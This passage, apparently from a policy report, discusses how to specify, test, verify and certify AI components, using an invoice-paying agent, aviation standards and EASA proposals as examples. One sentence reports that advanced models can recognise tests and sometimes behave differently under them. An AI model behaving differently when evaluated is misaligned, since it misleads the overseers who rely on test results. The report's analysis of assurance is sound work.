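Even together, these clauses may not determine the model's behaviour closely enough. The usual source for this argument is D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do about equally well on the standard test but behave differently under other conditions. Earlier researchers had studied related ideas, and the main contribution of D'Amour and colleagues was to demonstrate the problem across practical systems.

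The paper's first example is a standard model of an epidemic. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the number of people each patient infects per day and *D* is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The pairs *β* = 0.3, *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.7, *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so early case counts cannot distinguish them. However, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, compared with less than 5% with the second.

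The researchers trained models that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines things like the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They confirmed that the models scored about the same on the ordinary test, then gave them stress tests. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary score did not reliably predict which models would do better. The standard deviation was much smaller for some other changes, such as altered brightness (0.3 points).

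The researchers also trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times, producing 100 models that judged how similar two sentences are. The models' scores had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human judgements. The researchers then measured the correlation between each model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in each job. This ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to accuracy. A buyer could therefore not have relied on accuracy to avoid the model with the strongest stereotypes.

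A stress-test result applies only to the exact set of weights tested. A regulator cannot rely on it to approve a training method, because the next run may produce a different model. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) cites a recommendation from EASA and the company Daedalean that learning should be repeatable. Recording the random seed helps an inspector reproduce a model, but it does not show that the same training method would have produced an equally safe model with another seed.

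D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each required behaviour that the standard test does not guarantee. Their results suggest that this need not reduce ordinary accuracy, since models with similar scores on the standard test can differ a good deal in the required behaviour.

### Evidence from larger language models

BERT had 340 million weights, far fewer than current models. Researchers seldom repeat the full training of a large model because of the cost. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for the most advanced models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) used 50 training runs to study the effect of the seed, but its largest model had 410 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1.

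Some evidence suggests that larger models are more consistent across random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare words and content words, which is a concern for a system that reads supplier names.

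The evidence on fine-tuning is more direct. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 on a measure of harmfulness, depending only on the fine-tuning seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. A provider that fine-tunes a model for invoices should therefore expect some variation from the seed. Researchers have published few tests of whether two full training runs of a leading model would differ in important ways.

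### Models without a single purpose

All the clauses for the example agent are based on the assumption that the model's job is to read invoices, but its developer probably didn't have that job in mind. EASA first asks what task a system will support and what nobody should use it for, and the developer of a general-purpose model can answer only very broadly. A similar difficulty arises under the AI Act, because its high-risk rules depend largely on a system's intended purpose.

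Under DO-178C's upward trace, a reviewer would question any code that doesn't trace to a requirement. The example agent needs its model only to read invoices, so the model's other abilities would fail the trace.

Two firms therefore divide the work of specification. The model's developer controls the original training data and can train the model to avoid certain outputs. The invoice company knows what the agent is for, so it can specify the operational design domain and the error rate, but it cannot inspect most of the training. The AI Act requires suppliers to share information with providers of high-risk systems, which would help, but this duty would probably not apply to this agent.

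In practice, much of the company's specification is the prompt, the written instructions to the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that language models correctly inferred unstated requirements 41.1% of the time. Prompts that omitted requirements were also twice as likely to perform worse when the model or the prompt's wording changed. Writing every requirement into the prompt did not consistently help, because models have a limited ability to follow instructions and the requirements can conflict.

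Models also don't reliably point out the gap. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions after removing the detail that identified the subject. The models asked for clarification only 33.7% of the time, and 52.0% of the answers they attempted were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that running a model several times and comparing its answers often fails to reveal gaps in programming tasks, because models frequently settle on the same interpretation every time. If a prompt to "pay each invoice on its due date" doesn't mention disputed deliveries, the model may consistently pay for them.

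### Specifying the system instead

A common response is to specify the system around the model and leave the model largely unspecified. Stoica and colleagues distinguish a statement of what a task should achieve from a way to verify the result. Verification is sometimes much easier than the task. Anyone can check a proposed solution to *x*³ − *x* = 0 by substituting it into the equation, however the solver found it. Stoica and colleagues also cite a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. A minimum price would have stopped that offer without anyone having to specify how the chatbot should converse.

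This approach works if the harm can occur only through an interface that a checker controls, and if the checker can recognise the harm from the message and its own records. Payments to unapproved accounts meet both conditions. The approach is much weaker when the harm is in the meaning of free text. An Air Canada chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, and the airline had to honour the promise. To catch that mistake, a checker would have to interpret both the policy and the reply. The underlying problem, as Geng and colleagues describe it, is that writing a full specification for the inputs is no easier than programming the solution by hand. If the company could write rules that recognised every correct reading of an invoice, it would have little need for a learned model.

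Even where the approach works, the model usually needs some specification of its own. Suppose the system may make one wrong payment in 100,000, and a comparison with purchase orders catches 99 of every 100 wrong amounts. The model can then be wrong once in 1,000:

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

This is a much easier target than one in 100,000, but the 99% has to hold for the errors this particular model makes. The checker also cannot make the model useful. If the model misreads half the invoices and the checker blocks all of those, no money is sent to the wrong place, but those suppliers don't get paid.

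A law could still keep the upper part of the aviation chain. The provider would list the hazards, as NASA requires for its own software, and name the component that controls each one. The trace for a payment to an unapproved account would end at a line in the checker's code, and the trace for a bill for goods that never arrived would end at the delivery record and the person who signed it. If a trace ended at the language model, the provider would have to supply statistical evidence, and the regulator would know which safety claims depended on that evidence.

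## Checking a learned component by testing and by proof

Once the company has a specification for the example agent's language model, someone has to show that the model meets it. Suppose the specification allows the wrong payee or amount on no more than 1 in 1,000 invoices. The provider can run the model on sample invoices and count the errors. This works for any model but supports only fairly modest claims. The provider can also try to prove mathematically that a certain kind of error never happens. A proof can support a much stronger claim, but so far researchers can produce one only for certain networks and narrow properties.

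### The rule of three

Suppose a model makes no errors in *n* independent trials. If *p* is its true error rate, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 faultless invoices, the error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The provider needs 3,000 faultless invoices to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000, and 300,000 to support the target of one wrong payment in 100,000 for the whole system.

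The trials have to be independent. Three thousand invoices from one supplier, all with the same layout, are much weaker evidence than three thousand from different suppliers.

A test that allows no errors also often fails good models. With four errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 9.2/*n*, so a test of 10,000 invoices with at most four errors also supports a claim that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. A model with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000, three times better than the specification requires, would pass the shorter, zero-error test only 37% of the time and the longer test 76% of the time.

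Repeated attempts weaken either test. A model that only just misses the standard has about a 5% chance of passing. If a provider tests 20 such models on fresh invoices, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An inspector should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities generally interpret "extremely improbable", the standard for catastrophic failures on large aircraft, as about one failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 340 years.

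Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no statistical method gets around this limit. The first of two apparent shortcuts they consider is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the falling rate at which developers find faults while debugging. They show that such models still need far too much testing.

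The second shortcut is to run several separately written programs together. If two programs each failed in one hour out of 32,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could test each program to the one-in-32,000 level, but they could not confirm by experiment that the failures are independent at such low rates, because that would mean looking for joint failures over billions of hours. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs gives a good reason not to assume independence.

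The same difficulty affects the example agent. Its error budget assumed that comparing invoices with purchase orders catches 99 of every 100 wrong amounts the model proposes. To support that figure, the company needs to see the comparison catch about 300 of the model's own errors without missing any. A model that errs once in 1,000 invoices would have to process about 300,000 to make that many errors, and a direct test of the whole system would need the same number. The company could plant errors instead, but those may be easier to catch than the model's own. It can skip this testing only for types of error that it can prove, from the checker's code, will not get through, such as payments to unapproved accounts.

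Bev Littlewood reaches a similar conclusion about software in general. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, he describes the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify as "relatively modest". In 1993 he and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if all we know about a program is that it has run for *t* hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing.

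Aviation deals with the problem by relying on traced requirements and review, under DO-178C, instead of a tested failure rate for software. Traced requirements and review are only partly available for a learned component.

### Test-driving a car to prove it safe

The limit is less extreme for cars, but it is still a serious obstacle. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate the same rate. The answer, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also reports, was 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same result:

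3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance needed for one safety goal. They put the distance for some other goals at hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release, and that regulation would need to adapt as evidence arrived.

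Evidence about more frequent harms accumulates sooner. At the 2013 rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the equivalent distance is about 3.9 million miles. A regulator could set a pass mark for injuries, but this would assume that deaths follow the same pattern. A system might avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare, fatal fault.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025. Real use can therefore supply evidence on the scale that Kalra and Paddock described, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Waymo also changed its software during that period, so how useful the early miles are as evidence about the current version depends on what changed.

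### Why code coverage says little about a network

Aircraft engineers also measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. At DO-178C's most critical level, the tests must execute every statement, take every branch and show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the permission checker allows a payment if the supplier is on the list and the amount is within the limit. Three tests are enough: one in which both conditions hold, one in which only the supplier condition fails, and one in which only the amount condition fails. If the tests never execute some line, either they are incomplete or the code does something nobody asked for.

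A neural network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions with different weights, so a single input, such as an invoice, may execute almost every line. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues found that ten randomly chosen inputs executed all the code of each network they examined. Instead, they proposed measuring *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates.

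Neuron coverage is better matched to networks, but it has not proved a reliable guide to test quality. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues found that test sets with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects and contained less natural inputs. This is probably because a network's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons. A few tests might switch each of 300 neurons on and off, but those neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A law requiring 95% neuron coverage would be easy to enforce but would give very little assurance.

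### What a test result covers

A tested error rate may no longer hold if the mix of cases changes, but it still sets an upper limit if the change is bounded. If every kind of case is at most *w* times as common in use as in the test, then

error rate in use ≤ *w* × error rate in the test

Suppose invoices with forged changes of bank details make up 0.1% of the test invoices but 5% of those the company later receives. Then *w* is 50, and a tested error rate of 1 in 1,000 guarantees only that the later rate is at most 1 in 20. If the test contained no forged invoices, it sets no limit on the errors made on them.

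Researchers have also found that some advanced models can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently when they do. A good test result may therefore not hold in real use, even if the test cases are realistic.

### What a proof about a network establishes

Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) expresses the task as finding the minimum of a combination of the network's outputs:

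minimise Σ *cᵢfᵢ*(*x*) over all *x* in *S*

Here *S* is the set of inputs, *fᵢ*(*x*) is the network's *i*th output and the numbers *cᵢ* define the property. For an image classifier, the combination might be the score for "stop sign" minus the score for "speed limit". If its minimum over *S* is above zero, the network scores "stop sign" higher than "speed limit" for every image in *S*.

A very small network shows how a proof works and why one can fail. It has one input *x* between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and an output *y*:

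*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

These neurons, which output zero for any negative input, are called ReLUs. Suppose the specification requires *y* never to exceed 1.5. The simplest method works out a range for each quantity in turn. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2, which is not enough to prove the property. The property is still true, because the network computes the absolute value of *x* and *y* never exceeds 1. The method fails to prove it because it does not account for *h*₁ and *h*₂ never both being large at once. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns of mistakes from this kind of over-approximation. They can prevent a correct method from proving a true property, but not lead it to prove a false one.

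One remedy is to split the problem into two cases. If *x* is positive, *h*₂ is zero, and if *x* is negative, *h*₁ is zero. In both cases *y* is at most 1, which proves the property.

Another remedy is to keep track of how the quantities depend on one another. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a common way to do this with a *zonotope*, the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. In the small network, suitable approximations are

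*h*₁ = 0.25 + 0.5*x* + 0.25*e*₁

*h*₂ = 0.25 − 0.5*x* + 0.25*e*₂

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. When the two are added, the terms in *x* cancel, which leaves *y* between 0 and 1. This proves the property without any splitting.

### Why verification is hard

Splitting takes a lot of computation because each uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. All known methods for solving NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

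The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built this way. Each starts with a formula made of true-or-false variables, such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)". The network has one input per variable, and its first output can reach 1 only if some assignment of 0s and 1s makes the whole formula true. A second output rules out inputs between 0 and 1. A tool that could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

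Katz and colleagues also built Reluplex, a tool that delays splitting until it is necessary. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. One property is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises that the way is clear. This property covers a range of situations, not only small changes to a few recorded ones.

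The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. A counterexample is an input that violates the property, so a developer can use it to find and correct the fault.

### What the tools could verify in 2026

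The annual competition is the best public measure of progress because the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and the 2026 ranking had 13. α,β-CROWN won both years. The table gives its results on some of the 2026 problems. A problem is settled if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample.

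| Network | Number of weights | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct kind of advice over a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |
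| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel, which probably leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The vision transformers are tiny, but they have the same basic design as language models, including a mechanism called attention. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* explains that attention multiplies and divides quantities that are all uncertain, which makes it harder to bound than ordinary layers.

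One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and the organisers gave it full marks. This result deserves caution because the designers had removed the problems for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining set may not expose an incorrect tool. The organisers also penalised ACT for incorrect or unsupported answers to 10 problems elsewhere in the competition.

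Such errors matter for law because a claim that no counterexample exists is only as reliable as the tool, whereas anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties, including one for α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Rounding is another difficulty because many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the hardware it runs on rounds numbers. An input very close to the boundary may therefore give different results on different computers.

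Developers can make verification easier by training for it, but this reduces accuracy. One group of image classifiers in the competition was trained this way. One classifier was right on 83.5% of ordinary test images, and α,β-CROWN could prove it right and robust to pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range on 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%. A legal requirement for provable robustness could therefore make a system wrong more often in normal use.

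### The gap to language models

The competition problems closest to the example agent involve classifying sentences. One network is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a classifier with about 4,000 weights then assigns to a class. The tools check whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout a box of such lists that contains several rewordings of one sentence. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662.

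Even a successful proof covers only the small classifier. It doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. (Some of the counterexamples may also be points that no real sentence produces.)

Verifying a complete language model is much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, and an invoice may have hundreds of tokens. A verifier that can only run the model and observe its output would, in the worst case, have to try every possible text. It may need fewer tests if the permitted inputs have a strict structure, such as a form with fixed fields. That would help with some administrative systems, but the example agent needs a language model because invoices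 don't follow one form.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
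- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability, such as

*P*(unacceptable effect, according to the world model) ≤ *ε*

For the example agent, the world model might describe when customers pay, how long bank transfers take and how often suppliers submit false bills. The specification might require that the company can pay its staff every month. The verifier would then try to prove that following a proposed payment plan keeps the chance of missing payroll below 1 in 10,000. The language model could propose the plan without being verified itself, because the proof concerns the plan.

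The main objection is that a proof applies only to the world model, a mathematical description that may be inaccurate. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can describe the world accurately enough to rule out the most serious threats from AI. For example, the payment model might assume that every account on the approved list belongs to a supplier. If a dishonest employee adds their own account, the company loses money even though the proof is still mathematically correct.

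Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the world model, but reply that the model doesn't have to be complete or exact. It can allow for more possibilities than will occur, as a deliberate precaution. People can examine its assumptions, unlike those hidden in a network's weights. A runtime monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch the system to a safe fallback when they disagree.

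This reply is fairly convincing for systems with a limited range of effects, but much weaker for a general-purpose agent that can persuade people, write software and use the internet. Caution can also rule out useful actions. If the world model allows that any supplier might be a fraudster, the only payment plan that is provably safe from fraud is to pay nobody. A monitor can detect a wrong prediction only after something unexpected has happened, which may be too late if the harm is irreversible.

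The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. Its 2024 plan, which Dalrymple led, was to develop languages and tools for writing world models and specifications, use machine learning to produce systems with proofs, and test the results in areas such as electricity networks. It is a research programme, so it does not yet provide a method that a regulator could accept as a means of compliance.

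The clearest recent progress is in producing and checking proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and on 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. AI can also help build verifiers. Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, finished second in the 2026 network competition and received no penalties.

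These results make it more practical to prove things about ordinary software. A language model could rewrite the permission checker and supply a proof that no payment above €5,000 gets through. A small, trusted program could then check the proof, so the company would not have to trust the language model. It is much harder to measure whether a world model has left out something important, and faster proofs do not solve that problem.

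### Checks that could serve as a legal pass mark

Of these checks, only a statistical test could now serve as a legal pass mark for the example agent's language model. The rule might read: "Before release, the provider shall test the exact version to be released on 10,000 invoices, drawn at random from those received in the past year and not used in development. That version shall make no more than four errors on these invoices, and none on 300 further invoices that announce new bank details." Passing the first part would support a claim that the overall error rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and passing the second would support a limit of 1 in 100 for the riskier invoices. If two people each spend two minutes labelling every invoice, the main test takes about 670 hours of work. A provider with many customers could afford that, but a small company that builds its own agent perhaps could not.

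The regulator could make a proof the standard for approving a small network with a few numerical inputs, provided that the proved property covers the whole range in which the network will operate. ACAS Xu is the best example of such a network. The regulator should also require either a proof that a separate program can check or agreement between two independently developed tools. For the permission checker, the law could require either the same logic coverage in testing that aviation requires or a machine-checked proof of the checker's main rules.

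Robustness around individual images and neuron coverage are less suitable, although a developer can use the first to find weaknesses.

None of these checks can show that a large language model will cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours. If the law requires that level of safety, the provider has to show that other components prevent a catastrophe even when the model fails. If the provider can't show this, the regulator should refuse approval.

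## Certifying components and certifying whole systems

An approval covers a particular item under stated conditions. The item could be a single component, such as the example agent's language model, or the whole agent. Evidence about a component is only partly evidence about the whole agent. Aviation authorities keep component and whole-system approvals separate, even for equipment already fitted to many types of aircraft.

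### Approving a part and approving its installation

The FAA publishes minimum performance standards, called Technical Standard Orders, for articles such as altimeters, radios and seat belts. A manufacturer that meets one receives an authorisation for the article's design and production. The authorisation does not cover installation. Whoever installs the article must show that the particular aircraft still meets its airworthiness rules.

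Suppose a manufacturer has tested an altimeter at up to 55°C and developed its software to Level C, a middle grade under DO-178C. The installer has to find out how hot the equipment bay gets, whether nearby equipment disturbs the signal, and what a wrong reading would do in this aircraft. If pilots use the reading only as a cross-check, Level C may be enough. If an automatic landing system relies on it, a wrong reading could cause a crash, so the altimeter would be unacceptable despite its authorisation.

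The EU has an equivalent authorisation. EASA's *NPA 2025-11* (2025) proposes new ways for applicants to show they can design such articles, including a declaration. Even with greater confidence in the manufacturer, an installer would still need to find out how hot the equipment bay gets.

The FAA applied the same idea to software in a 2004 advisory circular on reusable software components. The developer of an operating system, for example, can get the FAA to accept its evidence and then reuse that evidence in later projects. The developer must tell each buyer which DO-178C objectives the evidence meets, which ones the buyer still has to meet, and what the software assumes about its surroundings. The buyer is usually responsible for timing, because it depends on the processor and on the other programs that share it.

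A certified permission checker would need a similar list. Suppose its certificate covers the property "refuses any amount above 500,000", where the amount is in cents (€5,000). A company connects it to a model that reports amounts in whole euros. The checker then passes a payment of €400,000, because 400,000 is below its limit. The certificate is accurate and the checker works correctly, but the installation is dangerous. An interface contract stating the unit would reveal the mismatch if somebody checked it in each installation.

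### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of an assumption that nobody had rechecked. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, published its report the following month.

Ariane 5's inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's position and movement, ran almost the same software as Ariane 4's. One function aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which had once let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers left the function in because changing working software seemed unwise.

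The function converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The programmers had examined seven such conversions. They protected four against overflow but left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they judged that those values would always stay small enough. They were right about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times faster, and the value became too large about 37 seconds after engine ignition.

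The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. This rule was designed for random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup makes sense. But the backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer received a diagnostic message from the failed unit, processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit. The rocket turned sharply, broke up and destroyed itself.

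Two decisions had kept the problem hidden. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial system, so nobody tested the unit against it. When engineers tested the complete flight system, they replaced the real unit with a simulation, partly because they considered the unit already fully qualified.

The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive. This was feasible for Ariane because a reviewer could list the seven conversions and work out the largest safe value for each. A language model also has limits on the inputs it can handle, but they are spread across its weights. A buyer who wants to reuse the model therefore depends on the developer's description of the test conditions and on new tests in the buyer's own conditions.

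### The AI constituent and the W-shaped process

EASA has the most detailed scheme for fitting learned components into this kind of certification. The scheme divides an aircraft system into conventional parts, which follow the existing standards, and *AI constituents*, which are sets of hardware and software that contain at least one trained model. In the example agent, the AI constituent would include the language model, the program that extracts text from a PDF and the program that puts the model's answer into the proposal's fields. The checker would be a conventional part.

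The developer of an AI constituent has to provide *learning assurance*. This means planned, documented work showing that the developer has found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the constituent performs well enough on new inputs and on slightly altered ones. EASA's March 2024 concept paper contains a first set of objectives for this work, but EASA does not yet regard them as definitive guidance.

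Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA and the company Daedalean proposed a W in 2020, with training in the first V and installation on the aircraft's hardware in the second. Its main steps are these:

1. The developer writes requirements for the constituent, including its operational design domain.
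2. The developer collects and labels data, checks that they cover that domain, and divides them into separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. The developer chooses a network design and training method, then trains the model.
4. At the middle peak of the W, the developer tests the trained model on data it has not seen and measures its robustness.
5. Engineers convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
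6. They repeat the tests on the converted model and combine it with the rest of the constituent.
7. Somebody independent checks the data and the training process again, and the developer verifies the complete constituent against its requirements.

Conversion needs its own tests because it can change the model. To save memory, engineers often store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. If the weights range from −1 to 1, the 256 possible values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes a weight by up to 0.004. In the worst case, a neuron that adds 1,000 weighted inputs of size 1 would be off by almost 4. Most rounding errors cancel out, but engineers can only find out whether enough of them do by testing the converted model.

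The separate test data in step 2 are just as important. EASA wants developers to quantify how well a model will do on new cases. One classical result states that, with probability 1 − *δ*,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*]

where *n* is the number of training examples and *N* is the number of different models that training could have produced. A small network with a million 8-bit weights has 256 to the power of one million possible settings, so ln *N* is about 5.5 million. With a million examples, the last term is about 1.7. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the result is true but useless. On a test set that played no part in training, only one model is under examination and *N* is 1. With *δ* = 0.05, 10,000 test cases then bring the term down to about 0.012. Tighter methods exist for both cases, and EASA sponsored a research project, MLEAP, partly to find practical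 ones.

The W gives an inspector many more records to examine than a final test score does, and it would have caught a mistake like Ariane's if the requirements in step 1 had included the new trajectory. An inspector still cannot trace a requirement to particular weights, so most of the assurance about the model's behaviour comes from tests.

### What EASA's proposals would allow

EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that it sorts AI systems into levels by how they share work with people. The table shows these levels and the state of EASA's guidance.

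| Level | What the system may do | State of the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gather and analyse information, with no link to a decision | No separate proposal |
| 1 | Help a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Concept papers since 2021; specifications proposed in November 2025 |
| 2 | Decide or act automatically while a person oversees it | Concept paper of March 2024; specifications proposed in November 2025 |
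| 3 | Operate with little or no human intervention at the time | Draft concept paper of June 2026 |

Each of the upper levels has subdivisions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, explains that a person can override a system at Level 3A but not at Level 3B.

The specifications are in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. They respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation only indirectly. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, they cover supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples labelled with the right answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data, at Levels 1 and 2. Most language models also go through reinforcement learning, so the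 proposal would not fully cover a model like the example agent's.

The notice contains a general framework. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, leaves changes to the rules for each part of aviation to later steps. EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to connect the framework to those rules. Until they are connected, the certification rules for large aircraft, for example, contain no provision to which the specifications connect.

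The next issue of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning and systems based on explicit logical rules. It also explores Level 3 operations in which the person responsible is elsewhere or absent. EASA (2026) consulted on it from 3 June to 12 August, and in September was still calling it a "proposed issue". It is guidance, so even the final version would not by itself authorise a Level 3 aircraft.

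EASA told Halldale that, for now, certified AI systems may not keep learning in service. Developers have to train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented change, while operators monitor performance. EASA would also limit, at first, how critical a function an AI system may perform. The ban on learning makes certification much simpler because the version in use stays the same as the approved one. It is less clear how the ban would apply to an agent that writes notes to itself and reads them later. Its weights never change, but a note such as "this supplier's invoices are always correct" could alter its behaviour as much as retraining would.

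Developers can seek certification before the rules are final. EASA has applied its concept papers to certification projects through *special conditions*, extra requirements that an authority sets for one design when existing rules do not cover a new feature. Because these conditions bind the applicant, they are the closest thing to an enforceable design approval for learned components in European aviation today. The cases in the March 2024 paper include a camera system that guides landings and an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing.

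The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks this direction is wrong. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision makers and that systems whose processing nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use. The association has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but its point about oversight deserves attention, because a pilot who cannot tell why a Level 2 system acted may not know when to intervene. Taken literally, its condition would exclude almost every neural network, even small ones whose outputs researchers can prove stay within set limits. EASA asks for explanations suited to the situation, which is more workable but leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement.

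EASA is also willing to accept less evidence when something else checks the result. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, it proposed that an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but should be qualified if people rely on the output without such a check. ASTM's standard for runtime monitors follows similar reasoning.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

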